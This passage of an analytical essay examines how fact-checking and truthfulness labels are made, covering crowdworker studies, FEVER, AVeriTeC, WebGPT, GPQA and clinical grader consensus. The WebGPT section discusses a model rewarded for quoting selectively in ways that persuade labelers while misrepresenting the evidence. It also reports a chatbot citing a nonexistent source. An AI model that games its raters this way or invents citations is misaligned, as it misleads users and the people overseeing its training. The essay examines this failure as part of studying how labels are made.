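Workers who found a verdict didn't always adopt it. Soprano inspected the Covid-19 claims that workers most often misjudged. For many of these claims, workers had found a fact-check with the correct verdict but changed the rating to suit their own opinion. One false claim said that church services would not resume until everyone was vaccinated, and workers treated it as an exaggeration meant to stress how serious things were. Workers also rated some "pants on fire" claims as true, probably because the person named really had said them. A few of these workers wrote in their justification that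 the claim was false. The fraction s in the formula is therefore smaller than the share of workers who see a verdict.

### Poor individual ratings and usable averages

Workers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.066 to 0.131 across the three rating scales and two sets of statements. Resnick's workers who did their own research reached 0.458 on a similar measure, though they judged whole articles instead of single sentences by politicians.

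Averaging ten such ratings still helps. With ρ again as the correlation between two workers' ratings, the averages of two separate groups of k workers should correlate at

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With alpha as a rough stand-in for ρ and k = 10, this gives 0.41 to 0.60. A different group of ten rated each statement on each of the three scales, which allows a check. The groups' averages correlated across scales at about 0.55 to 0.60 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.50 for the Australian ones. Groups of ten with so little agreement would produce correlations about this low even if they all used the same scale, though Roitero and colleagues take the modest figures as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. With ρ = 0.1, a project would need 36 workers per statement for two groups' averages to correlate at 0.8.

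The workers' average ratings rose with the experts' labels, except that workers couldn't tell "pants on fire" from "false". With six separate PolitiFact labels, the ratings for neighbouring labels never differed significantly. When the team merged the labels into two groups of 60 statements, the ratings for the two groups differed significantly at the 0.01 level on every scale. The team concluded that the crowd can distinguish true from false statements "with good accuracy".

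A significant difference between groups is a weaker result than accurate labels, and the team reports no error rate for the merged labels. With 60 statements in each group, a gap of half a standard deviation is significant at the 0.01 level before any correction for multiple tests. At that gap, a randomly chosen statement from the truer group would get a higher average than one from the falser group only about 64% of the time. The real separation may be much better, but we can't tell from the published tests.

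In the Covid-19 study, workers chose the expert's exact label 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their political views. Random guessing among six equally common labels would succeed 17% of the time. In one comparison, workers' ratings missed the expert's label by 1.41 to 1.46 levels on average, while choosing "half true" for every claim would miss by 1.5. But the average ratings from the first two batches of workers, collected a month apart, correlated at 0.87 and rose with the experts' labels. Ten ratings together could therefore rank the claims, even though a single rating was almost useless for identifying a claim's level of truth.

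### Who judged better

Roitero and colleagues measured each worker's discernment as the difference between their ratings of true and false statements, standardised against other workers' ratings. Discernment correlated weakly with performance on the reflection test (0.154) and with age (0.125). Reflection accounts for about 2% of the variance in discernment, though the team calls the link moderate. Education and income made no significant difference.

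Liberals scored 0.45 higher than conservatives (interval 0.03 to 0.88), or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Opponents of a wall on the southern border also did better than supporters, while party and views on climate policy made no significant difference. With so many comparisons, some of these results may be due to chance. In the Covid-19 study, the reflection test did not predict quality, and the only political difference was that very conservative workers did somewhat worse. Soprano and colleagues also gave more weight to workers with better reflection scores, but this did not bring the averages closer to the experts'.

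The team expected American workers to know less about Australian politics, so the Australian statements come closer to testing what people can find out from scratch. But the two sets of statements have different label scales and come from different fact-checkers, so comparing the scores can't show how much prior knowledge contributed.

### Which pages workers chose

Workers spread their choices over the first page of results. In the 2020 study, 15% of the pages they submitted were the top result, 15% were the third, and 3% were the tenth. The most-used sites were Wikipedia, YouTube, *The Guardian* and FactCheck. Wikipedia's published share is 17% to 23%, but the published shares add up to about 100% over only 13 to 16 sites, so they presumably exclude pages from less popular sites.

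Roitero and colleagues conclude that workers made an effort and tended to find trustworthy sources. The list only partly supports this, since it also includes Blogspot and Quizlet, a flashcard site. When Soprano later looked for careless answers to the Covid-19 claims, one of his examples of an irrelevant source was a page from a flashcard site.

A wide spread of choices can also be a sign of carelessness. In the first round of the Covid-19 study, about 40% of workers chose the top result. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, 2021) describes later rounds that repeated the task with both new and returning workers. New workers in the third and fourth rounds spread their choices more evenly over the results, which Soprano interprets as random clicking. Other evidence supports this interpretation. Average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first round to 140 in the fourth.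 Among the answers he inspected, the share with an irrelevant page and an empty justification rose from 15% to 75%. Returning workers took longer than new ones and did at least as well in most comparisons. A log of chosen pages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long workers took and reading some of what they wrote.

### Predicting the verdict from the search

Soprano and colleagues tried to predict the expert's verdict from what a single worker did. Workers had rated each statement's overall truthfulness and seven other qualities, such as precision, neutrality and the speaker's trustworthiness. The model received the worker's identity, these ratings, and a summary of the search. To make the summary, the team joined the worker's query to the title, snippet and domain of the chosen page and converted the text into 300 numbers that represent its meaning. The best method was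 a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Verdicts to predict | Guessing | Next-best method | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, 6 labels | 0.167 | 0.391 | 0.556 |
| ABC, 3 labels | 0.333 | 0.579 | 0.667 |
| ABC, 30 original labels | 0.134 | 0.203 | 0.518 |

The figures are shares of correct predictions, and "guessing" is the best result without any information about the statement. The search text was the most important input to the random forest. Accuracy fell when the team removed the workers' identities or their ratings, but the paper gives no accuracy for a model without the search text, so readers can't tell how much the searches added. In a separate analysis, the workers' overall truthfulness ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the experts' labels, which suggests that the ratings alone would not have done well.

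The high accuracies probably don't mean that the model learned to recognise good evidence. The team divided the data into three parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other two, but doesn't describe keeping all ten judgments of a statement in the same part. If the division was random, then for each judgment being tested, the training data included about six of the other nine judgments of the same statement, along with the correct verdict. Each of the ten workers judging Abbott's claim is likely to search for "carbon tax" and "$550", so the model could recognise the statement from the query and repeat the verdict it had seen in training.

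The accuracies fit this explanation well. If the model recognises a share m of the statements and guesses the rest with accuracy g, its accuracy is m + (1 − m) × g. Solving for m gives 47% for PolitiFact, 50% for the three ABC labels and 44% for the thirty. Thirty labels were apparently about as easy for the model as three, which is what we would expect if it recognised the statements. If it judged evidence instead, thirty should be much harder, because it would have to tell "overstated" from "misleading".

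A fair test would use statements that are absent from the training data. It would compare a model given the search records with two baselines, one given only the ratings and one given only the statement's text, since search queries repeat much of that text. The gain over both would show how much information the search adds about the verdict. The team has released the data, so anyone could run this test.

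### Different pages or different readings

With a log, researchers can investigate why two open-book labelers disagree. The labelers may have read different pages, which contributes to the variance due to the evidence in the earlier formula for the variance of slow labels. Or they may have read the same page in different ways, which contributes to the leftover variance.

One can estimate these two variances by comparing pairs of workers who judged the same statement. Suppose, with invented figures on the six-level scale, that the squared difference between two ratings averages 3.0 for pairs who submitted the same page and 4.0 for pairs who submitted different ones. Halving the first average gives a variance of 1.5 among people who rely on the same page, and halving the difference between the averages gives the extra 0.5 that comes from relying on different pages. In this example, most of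 the disagreement would remain under a supplied-evidence rule, which gives everyone the same source.

None of the team's papers makes this comparison. Ten workers judge each statement, which gives 45 pairs of workers. If all ten saw the same results and chose among them in the proportions of the 2020 study, about five of those pairs would choose the same page. Different queries would lower that number, but 180 statements on three scales should still provide enough matching pairs for a rough estimate.

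The estimate would have weaknesses because workers chose their own pages. A worker who already believes Abbott may pick a page that supports him, so some of the variance attributed to pages would come from prior opinions. Workers may also have learned more from the snippets, or from pages they opened but didn't submit, than from the page they submitted.

Some differences between result pages come from the search engine itself. Soprano compared Covid-19 workers who had pasted the same claim into the engine as their query. Two such workers shared about 64% of their top ten sites if they were in the same round, but only 42% if they were in different rounds. Requiring everyone to type the same words would therefore not give everyone the same evidence.

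The log can't show how much searching improved the ratings, because every worker had to search and the team collected no closed-book ratings for comparison. The logged times don't show this either, since 85 seconds at a search page include an unknown amount of thinking. Some workers may have decided from memory and looked for a page afterwards. The 2021 task made this easier by asking for the rating before the page. If the log has a time for each click, one could count how often workers chose a rating before typing any query, but those ratings would still come from people who expected to search.

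The team could have measured the information gain by hiding the search box from a randomly chosen group with the same time limit. Another group with unfiltered search would have shown how much access to the verdicts raises the score. In the 2021 study, 200 workers paid $2 each provided ten ratings for each of the 180 statements, so each extra group would have cost about $400 in wages.

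## Labels tied to fixed sources: FEVER, AVeriTeC and WebGPT

Workers in the studies by Roitero and colleagues could each justify a rating with a different page, so two labels on the same claim might depend on different evidence. Researchers who build datasets for automated fact-checking often avoid this by tying every label to a stated set of sources. Their labelers judge only whether those sources support the claim, which is a narrower question than the workers answered.

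### FEVER: Wikipedia without the labeler's own knowledge

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presented 185,445 short claims checked against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular articles, then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping one country for another or adding a detail. In a separate step, annotators who didn't know the original sentence labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". They also had to select the sentences that justified each "supported" or "refuted" label.

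FEVER's labeling page showed the introductions of the Wikipedia article on the claim's subject and of the articles it linked to. Annotators could use any search engine to find another Wikipedia article, and the page then loaded its introduction too. The rule therefore falls between open-book labeling and labeling from supplied evidence. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

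FEVER's guidelines told annotators to apply common sense to what they read but not to use their own knowledge of the world. Annotators had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave them more reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. A closed-book rule has annotators work from memory without sources, but FEVER had them rely on a single source.

The claim "Shakira is Canadian" shows the consequences most clearly. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to label it "not enough info", though most people would call it false. Wikipedia described her as a Colombian singer, but a person can have two citizenships, so that description doesn't rule out a Canadian one.

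A true claim can also be labelled "not enough info". Suppose an actress practised law for a year before her first film, but her Wikipedia article mentions this only in a later section on her early life. The annotator sees the introduction, which describes her only as an actress. This doesn't support the claim that she was a lawyer, and it doesn't refute it either, because the guidelines warn that a list of someone's jobs may be incomplete. Since other public information might settle the claim, the annotator would have to choose "not enough info", even if they had once hired her as a lawyer.

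Even "refuted" doesn't always mean false. One example of a refutation in the guidelines pairs the claim "Water occurs artificially" with a sentence saying that water also occurs in nature. But burning hydrogen makes water, so the claim is arguably true.

Five annotators labeled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.684. Given how often each label occurs in the dataset, this means two annotators chose the same label about 80% of the time. The professional fact-checkers who judged fresh news for Aslett and colleagues reached only 0.42. But this doesn't show that fixed sources improve agreement, because FEVER's claims average about nine words and most restate or distort something in Wikipedia.

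Annotators' own knowledge also influenced some labels. For example, they might easily accept a sentence about David Beckham playing for Manchester United as support for "David Beckham was with United", although many other things are called United. A reviewer can catch this mistake by checking the sentence the annotator had to select. A "not enough info" label has no selected sentence to check, and it depends on how thoroughly the annotator searched.

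To see how much annotators missed, Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of the evidence sentences that the experts found. Many of the missing sentences were redundant (one expert added 34 for "Akshay Kumar is an actor"), and when the team checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label. Missing evidence matters more when scoring automated systems, because they get no credit for a correct label unless their evidence matches the annotators'. Among 961 apparent errors by the team's own system, 22% involved evidence that annotators had missed. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the organisers of a later competition therefore checked any new evidence that entrants found and added it to the test set.

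*FEVEROUS* (2021) introduced a dataset in which evidence can be table cells as well as sentences. That would help with claims like Romney's, which a budget table can settle more directly than a paragraph can.

A fixed collection also makes labels easier to predict, because developers can give a system the same June 2017 copy of Wikipedia that the annotators used.

### AVeriTeC: one person searches and another reads

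FEVER's claims are artificial. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, instead used 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Different annotators handled each claim at each step:

1. An annotator reads the fact-checking article and rewrites the claim so that it makes sense by itself. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women", for example, becomes a claim about Nigeria.
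2. A searcher turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers them from web pages, then gives a provisional verdict. The fact-checking article itself doesn't count as a source.
3. A reader sees only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gives a verdict with a written justification.

If the searcher and the reader disagree, new annotators repeat both steps. If the new pair also disagrees, the team drops the claim. Besides FEVER's three labels, annotators can choose "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". This label covers claims that are literally true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed.

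The reader works under a supplied-evidence rule, so the procedure tests whether the recorded evidence is enough to support the searcher's verdict. It often wasn't, since about 27% of the claims in the finished dataset had needed a second round. The share among all claims must have been higher, because the team dropped those that failed twice. Some searchers may have relied on something in the fact-checking article that they didn't write down, and some readers may have weighed the same answers differently. Other open-book projects could add such a reader, which would take one more short judgment per item. The whole annotation cost €40,835, or about €9 for each claim the team kept.

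Dropping disputed claims makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the dataset easier than the claims that fact-checkers actually face. The published agreement is for the easier set. A new group of annotators repeated the searcher's step for 100 finished claims, and their verdicts matched the original ones with a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that people guessing at random would choose each of the four labels equally often, so the raw agreement is

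0.25 + 0.75 × 0.619 ≈ 0.71

Agreement was 0.503 by Fleiss' kappa, the measure used for FEVER. Annotators therefore agreed less on real claims checked against the open web than on claims checked against Wikipedia sentences.

Two searchers could reach the same verdict by asking different questions. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one asked how the country ranked in Africa, while the other asked how many litres the average person drank. The overlap between two searchers' questions and answers was generally low, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that this was often because the searchers had used different sources or wording to reach the same verdict.

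The question-and-answer pairs could also help fill the fast open-book cell. Claims have 2.6 questions on average, so many people could read the answers in thirty seconds, and a reader has already confirmed that the answers are enough to reach a verdict. But AVeriTeC's verdicts shouldn't be the reference labels in such an experiment, because the reader based them on the same answers.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

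Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, an annotator may label "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, because so much information about her is available that a connection to Canada would almost certainly have turned up. The same claim can therefore have different labels in FEVER and AVeriTeC.

The guidelines are more cautious about the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew should choose "not enough evidence", because records of one might not be online. The guidelines give the same advice for a claim that India's government had announced an internet shutdown. The annotator found no announcement, but the usual official channels didn't publish in English.

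Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Let d be the chance that a search would find supporting evidence if the claim were true. If a search would never find such evidence for a false claim, then after an unsuccessful search

new odds that the claim is true = old odds × (1 − d)

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. If d = 0.99, which might be reasonable for a claim about Shakira's citizenship, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 1%. If d = 0.3, for a claim about an old curfew, the chance falls only to 41%. FEVER's annotators mostly had to ignore this kind of inference, while AVeriTeC's had to use their judgment to estimate d. That probably makes AVeriTeC's labels closer to the truth, but it gives annotators another thing to disagree about.

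### Evidence dated after the claim

Suppose someone claims in January that officials destroyed ballots, and an inquiry finds in March that they didn't. The right label is "refuted" if labelers can use the inquiry's report, but it may be "not enough evidence" if they can use only what was available in January. A developer who wants a system to judge claims as they appear needs the January label, because the system won't have the March report. Pages published after the claim may also include fact-checks of the claim itself.

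Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave annotators a version of Google that was supposed to return only pages published before the claim. They acknowledge that later pages can get through. Google estimates publication dates and sometimes gets them wrong, and when annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which can be several days later. In the development set (500 claims set aside for tuning systems), about 6% of answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the claim. At about 2.75 answers per claim, up to one claim in six could have such an answer. The date rule allows these answers, but the annotator still saw a published verdict.

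The AVeriTeC team also ordered the dataset by date, with the test claims running from the end of October 2020 to December 2021. A language model trained only on earlier text couldn't have seen the fact-checks of those claims. Current models are trained on more recent text, so they may have seen them.

To let developers work offline, the AVeriTeC team released a store of roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes a competition on the dataset. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on the development set that give a rough idea of how much the store helps a model. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 53.2% without any evidence, while InFact, a system that uses GPT-4o with the store, reached 72.4%. Part of the 19-point difference may be due to the system splitting the work into several steps rather than asking the model a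 single question.

Fact-checkers tend to choose false claims, and 61% of AVeriTeC's development claims are labeled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score almost eight points higher than GPT-4o did without evidence. Tests of newer models on AVeriTeC should report that baseline too.

### WebGPT: the answer comes with its own references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied a fixed-source rule to answers written by an AI model. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer questions by searching the web and quoting passages from the pages it opened. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quoted passages, and the team used these preferences for training.

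A comparison took about ten minutes. Labelers rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim in the answer was supported, and then gave an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The instructions therefore gave labelers more room than FEVER's did to use what they already knew.

Nakano and colleagues didn't require labelers to do their own research because they considered such research difficult and subjective. A claim can be technical or vague, and checking it may take an expert even with a search engine. Clear instructions are easier to write for deciding whether a passage supports a claim, and the team argues that this also makes labelers agree more. That is plausible, but the team didn't compare these labelers with a group that did research. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, counting it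 as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other had a preference. Random choices would agree about half the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.46. Labelers also judged usefulness and coherence, which may have lowered agreement.

The weakness of WebGPT's design is that its labelers saw passages chosen by the model whose answer they were judging, whereas Resnick's workers saw links that other raters had found. Nakano and colleagues worried that their procedure rewards a model for quoting whatever labelers will find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

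A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant pages seem to support a claim, and a model reads n of them and quotes a supportive one if it finds any. The chance that the labeler sees a supportive quotation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a random page has a 0.60 chance of containing a supportive quotation if the claim is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false (both numbers are invented). If the model reads one page, a supportive quotation is 12 times as likely for the true claim. If it reads 20, the chance of finding at least one is nearly 1 for the true claim and 0.64 for the false one, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. The labeler sees the same quotation either way and can't tell how many unsupportive pages the model also read. WebGPT's best version added another round of selection. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by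 a second model trained on the labelers' preferences.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem, because WebGPT usually accepted assumptions built into a question. To illustrate this failure, they chose a question that asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed. WebGPT's answer began by asserting that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it quoted a highly unreliable source. The question came from TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the whole test, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, which was better than GPT-3, but the rest were false even after training that rewarded well-supported answers. The team partly blames the difference between these questions and the ones used in training.

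The incentive to quote selectively comes from the labeling rule, so it remains even though current models make far fewer crude mistakes than one based on GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues expected more capable models to make the problem worse. They suggest debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim, so that the labeler would see some of the pages that a one-sided search leaves out.

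### Raters who may search

Nakano and colleagues also had new contractors compare WebGPT's answers with the most upvoted answers on Reddit. The team removed the references from WebGPT's answers, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and told the contractors to use a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious to them. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. In a separate comparison, labelers who had the references and weren't required to do research preferred WebGPT's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time.

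The gap between 69% and 56% is not evidence about the value of searching, because the competing answers, the raters and the instructions all differed. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with references more meaningful, partly because accuracy is hard to judge without them.

The 2025 study by Jain and colleagues can't show the effect of letting raters search either, because all of its raters were allowed to. A direct test would randomly assign raters to two groups, give both groups the same pairs of answers with the same references, and let only one group search. Experts could then judge the pairs on which the groups disagreed, which would show how often quotations had misled the raters who couldn't search.

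*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compared people with and without search tools, but they were writing answers, not rating them. To set a human standard for LaMDA, Google's conversational model, the team asked crowdworkers to reply to the same kinds of prompts. Among replies that made factual claims, it measured the share whose claims authoritative sources could support, which it called groundedness. Crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often when they had the tools. Searching takes time, so the improvement may not come from information alone. The measure also favours searchers, because any statement they copy from a source has that source's support.

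The team also measured informativeness, the share of all replies that contain well-supported information. LaMDA did better than crowdworkers without the tools but far worse than crowdworkers with them, so whether it was above or below "human level" depended on whether the crowdworkers had the tools.

When collecting LaMDA's training data, the team also skipped the source check if three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, and treated the claim as common knowledge. This saves effort on claims such as "horses have four legs", but three people can easily share a misconception.

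### Support by these sources

A fixed-source label depends on the claim, the sources, and a rule for claims the sources don't settle, so changing the sources or the rule can change the label even when the facts stay the same. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" in their labels because Wikipedia isn't the only source worth checking. They also found inconsistencies within Wikipedia, where articles ranked Pakistan's economy both 41st and 42nd in the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues likewise state that their labels relate only to the evidence annotators found, which includes 85 answers from sites on a list of unreliable sources.

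How much a label says about the truth depends on how well the sources cover the subject. The figures here are invented, for a set with equal numbers of true and false claims:

| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough info |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| False claims | 2% | 50% | 48% |

In this set, 97% of the claims labelled "supported" are true (0.70 / 0.72), so "supported" is a good substitute for "true". Among claims labelled "not enough info", 37% are true (0.28 / 0.76). A developer who counted all of these as false would mislabel 28% of the true claims, mostly on subjects the sources cover poorly. "Supported" would be a weaker sign of truth if the sources were less reliable or if the system being judged chose the quotations.

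A correct verdict can also lack support. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested ChatGPT without search, it correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, but it cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture as evidence. A project that scores only verdicts would miss this error.

A claim can also become false while its source still supports it. Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate their search tool with a result that gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 35. A label marking "Nadal is 35" as supported by this source is still correct, although Nadal is now 40. Anyone who reuses fixed-source labels therefore needs the sources and their dates as well as the verdicts.

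## Experts, non-experts with web access, and consultation among colleagues

FEVER's annotators needed no specialist training to judge claims about singers and footballers, because most people can understand the introduction to a Wikipedia article. In science and medicine, a labeler can have the right page open and still not know what follows from it. How much it helps to search or think longer in these fields depends on what the labeler already knows, and sometimes on whether they can ask a colleague.

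### Science questions that resist a search engine

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-choice questions to be too hard for outsiders with a search engine. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field then tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts. The online commentary *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, published by From the New World, describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other fields, so they were not typical web users.

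Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. The non-experts scored 34% despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average, while the experts scored 65%. Guessing would score 25%. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k is about 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts.

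Some accounts put the experts at 74%. Zollicoffer and colleagues explain the higher figure as leaving out questions that the experts later recognised as flawed, but it actually allows for the experts' own mistakes. The GPQA team read the experts' comments and found that in 25% of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives

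0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

This figure is useful for judging the reference labels because it estimates how often an expert would accept the writer's answer. The 65% figure is fairer for comparing the two groups, since the non-experts got no credit for mistakes they might have recognised afterwards.

### Why the pages were not enough

Suppose a question asks what a sequence of four chemical reactions produces. A non-expert has to work out what to type, recognise which result describes the right reaction, and apply it to the molecule in the question. Someone who succeeded at each step half the time would find the answer to only 12.5% of such questions, and guessing the rest would bring the score to 34%. These success rates are invented, and others would fit GPQA's result equally well, but they show how a person can be fairly competent at every step of a search and still gain little from it.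 The physician trial, in which a medical reference widened the gap between stronger and weaker candidates, suggests the same.

Four-choice questions also hide failed searches, because people who find nothing can still guess. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing on Korean subjects, let people leave questions unanswered. Participants could use any conventional search engine for up to 30 minutes but no AI assistants. On 60 questions, they gave 9 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, and left 44 blank. If each question had offered four options and they had guessed on the 44, they would have got about 11 more right, for a score of 33%. Researchers who allow blanks learn much more about their labelers' searches than they would from that score. Participants probably had more trouble finding the pages than understanding them, since the questions were hard even for native Korean speakers.

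The experts' lead on GPQA could come from facts they remember or from inferences they have learned to make. From the New World argues that GPQA tests information retrieval more than reasoning. Comparing expert and non-expert scores can't show which explanation is right, because a chemist who remembers how a molecule reacts and one who works it out both get the question right. It could help to test a group of non-experts who are given every fact needed for a question. If they still failed, they would lack the ability to use the facts.

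### The missing group without the web

GPQA doesn't show how much the web helped the non-experts, because none of them answered without it. Their information gain is SO − SC, and GPQA measured only SO. If they would have scored at least 25% without the web, the rate expected from guessing, then the web added at most about 9 points. The gain could be larger if the wrong options were tempting enough to push closed-book scores below 25%. It could also be close to zero, since a doctoral student in physics may already know some chemistry.

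Expertise is therefore a third factor, alongside time and access. Each of the four combinations of time and access needs separate scores for experts and non-experts, for a total of eight. A project that hires experts and gives them web access can't attribute their advantage over ordinary labelers to web access.

### How selecting hard questions changes the human score

Most current reports of GPQA scores use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe it as the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong. This rule selects difficult questions, but it also lowers those non-experts' score on the subset, because questions were kept partly on the basis of their wrong answers.

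To see this, suppose three non-experts try each question and every question is equally hard, with a 34% chance that any one of them gets it right. All three fail on 28.7% of the questions, and exactly one succeeds on 44.4%. The rule keeps these questions and drops the rest. Among the ones it keeps, the share of correct answers is

(0.444 × 1/3) / (0.287 + 0.444) ≈ 0.20

The non-experts' score has fallen from 34% to 20%, which is below guessing, even though the remaining questions are no harder than the ones the rule removed. New non-experts would still score 34% on them. Real questions vary in difficulty, so Diamond is presumably also harder than the full set, but part of any drop in its validators' scores comes from selecting questions that they got wrong by chance. The rule inflates experts' scores because it keeps questions that they got right. Both effects exaggerate the gap between experts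 and non-experts.

The human scores of 65% and 34% cover all the questions the GPQA team collected, before any filtering, but Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of tests for AI models, gives them as scores on Diamond. The experts' 65% and the 96% that OpenAI reported on Diamond for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are therefore scores on different sets of questions.

Fresh non-experts would give a fairer idea of how hard Diamond is for outsiders. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from online workers with experience of evaluating AI models. On 88 Diamond questions, individual answers were right 38.3% of the time and majority votes 44.3%. But the workers could use AI tools as well as the web, as long as they did not rely only on AI, and the team encouraged them to spend no more than ten minutes on a question.

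They probably didn't just copy answers from a chatbot. GPT-5-mini, the model in the study, got 68.2% of the same questions right. If the workers' tools were equally good and everyone else did no worse than guessing, at most 31% of the answers were copies:

(38.3 − 25) / (68.2 − 25) ≈ 0.31

The human score may also be too high because the correct answer to every Diamond question in this study was Option 1. Xu and colleagues think this is unlikely to have mattered much, but any worker who tended to pick the first option when unsure would have scored higher as a result.

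### Saying what the people could use

A reader can't interpret a human score without knowing what help the participants were allowed to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe the participants in a human baseline, how they were recruited and how their performance was elicited, including the time allowed and resources such as internet access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

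The rules vary enough that they need to be stated. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, gave people up to five hours per challenge and let them use any internet resource except AI. It asked them to list their sources, and required those working through the freelance site Upwork to record their screens. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its human participants use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Its human baseline is therefore the score of a person working with a strong model. This is a sensible comparison for an employer deciding whether to leave the work to an agent, but it can't show how well people would do without AI.

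Papers should also report how participants prepared. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them to read about the field for another 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. They received only a high-level summary of the problem in advance. The task's time limit doesn't include this reading, which is open-book work and may well affect the result. The reading also makes it harder to separate the effects of access and expertise, because someone who has read about a subject for 16 hours starts the task knowing more. GPQA's non-experts had about half an hour in total, and with two days they might have closed some of the gap with the experts.

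### Specialists who discussed the same photograph

An open-book rule can also allow labelers to consult each other. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, using photographs of the retina. Three retinal specialists first worked alone, grading each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to vision loss. The five-point scale ran from none to proliferative, the most severe grade. The specialists then reviewed every photograph with any disagreement, partly in live sessions, until they reached consensus. They all had the same photographs, so the discussion added their colleagues' views but no new scans or tests of the patient.

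Of the 1,813 gradable photographs, the consensus differed from the specialists' earlier majority vote on 113, or 6%. Because most of the eyes were healthy, this figure understates how often discussion changed the grade of a diseased eye. Among the 335 photographs with some disease according to the consensus, the grade changed on 104, or 31%.

| Consensus grade | Photographs | Majority vote had the same grade |
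|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 99% |
| Mild | 125 | 50% |
| Moderate | 144 | 82% |
| Severe | 50 | 72% |
| Proliferative | 16 | 94% |

In 97 of the 113 changes, the consensus was more severe than the majority vote, probably in part because a vote ignores disease that only one specialist has noticed. Working alone, the specialists identified 74.6%, 74.4% and 82.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. If they missed cases independently, at least two of them would identify about 87% of these eyes, close to the 88.1% that the majority vote identified. Only one specialist would notice the disease in another 12%. That specialist would be outvoted, but could persuade the others in a discussion by pointing to the disease in the photograph. Such cases could account for almost all of the 11.9% that the vote missed, though the published tables don't show how many of the missed cases were identified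 by exactly one specialist.

The consensus was also the reference label, so by this measure discussion could never make a grade worse. If two specialists talked the third out of a correct grade, the correct grade would count as the error. One specialist's grades matched the consensus as closely as the majority vote did, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 for both. That person may have been the best judge of the three or the most persuasive. The procedure also couldn't correct a mistake that all three had made, because they discussed only the images they disagreed on. To show that discussion improves accuracy, a project would need an independent standard, such as a more detailed scan of the same eye.

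Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions graded the same photographs. Their majority vote detected 83.8% of moderate or worse disease, compared with 74.9% to 76.4% for each of them alone. Voting therefore also helped graders whose opinions had not shaped the reference label.

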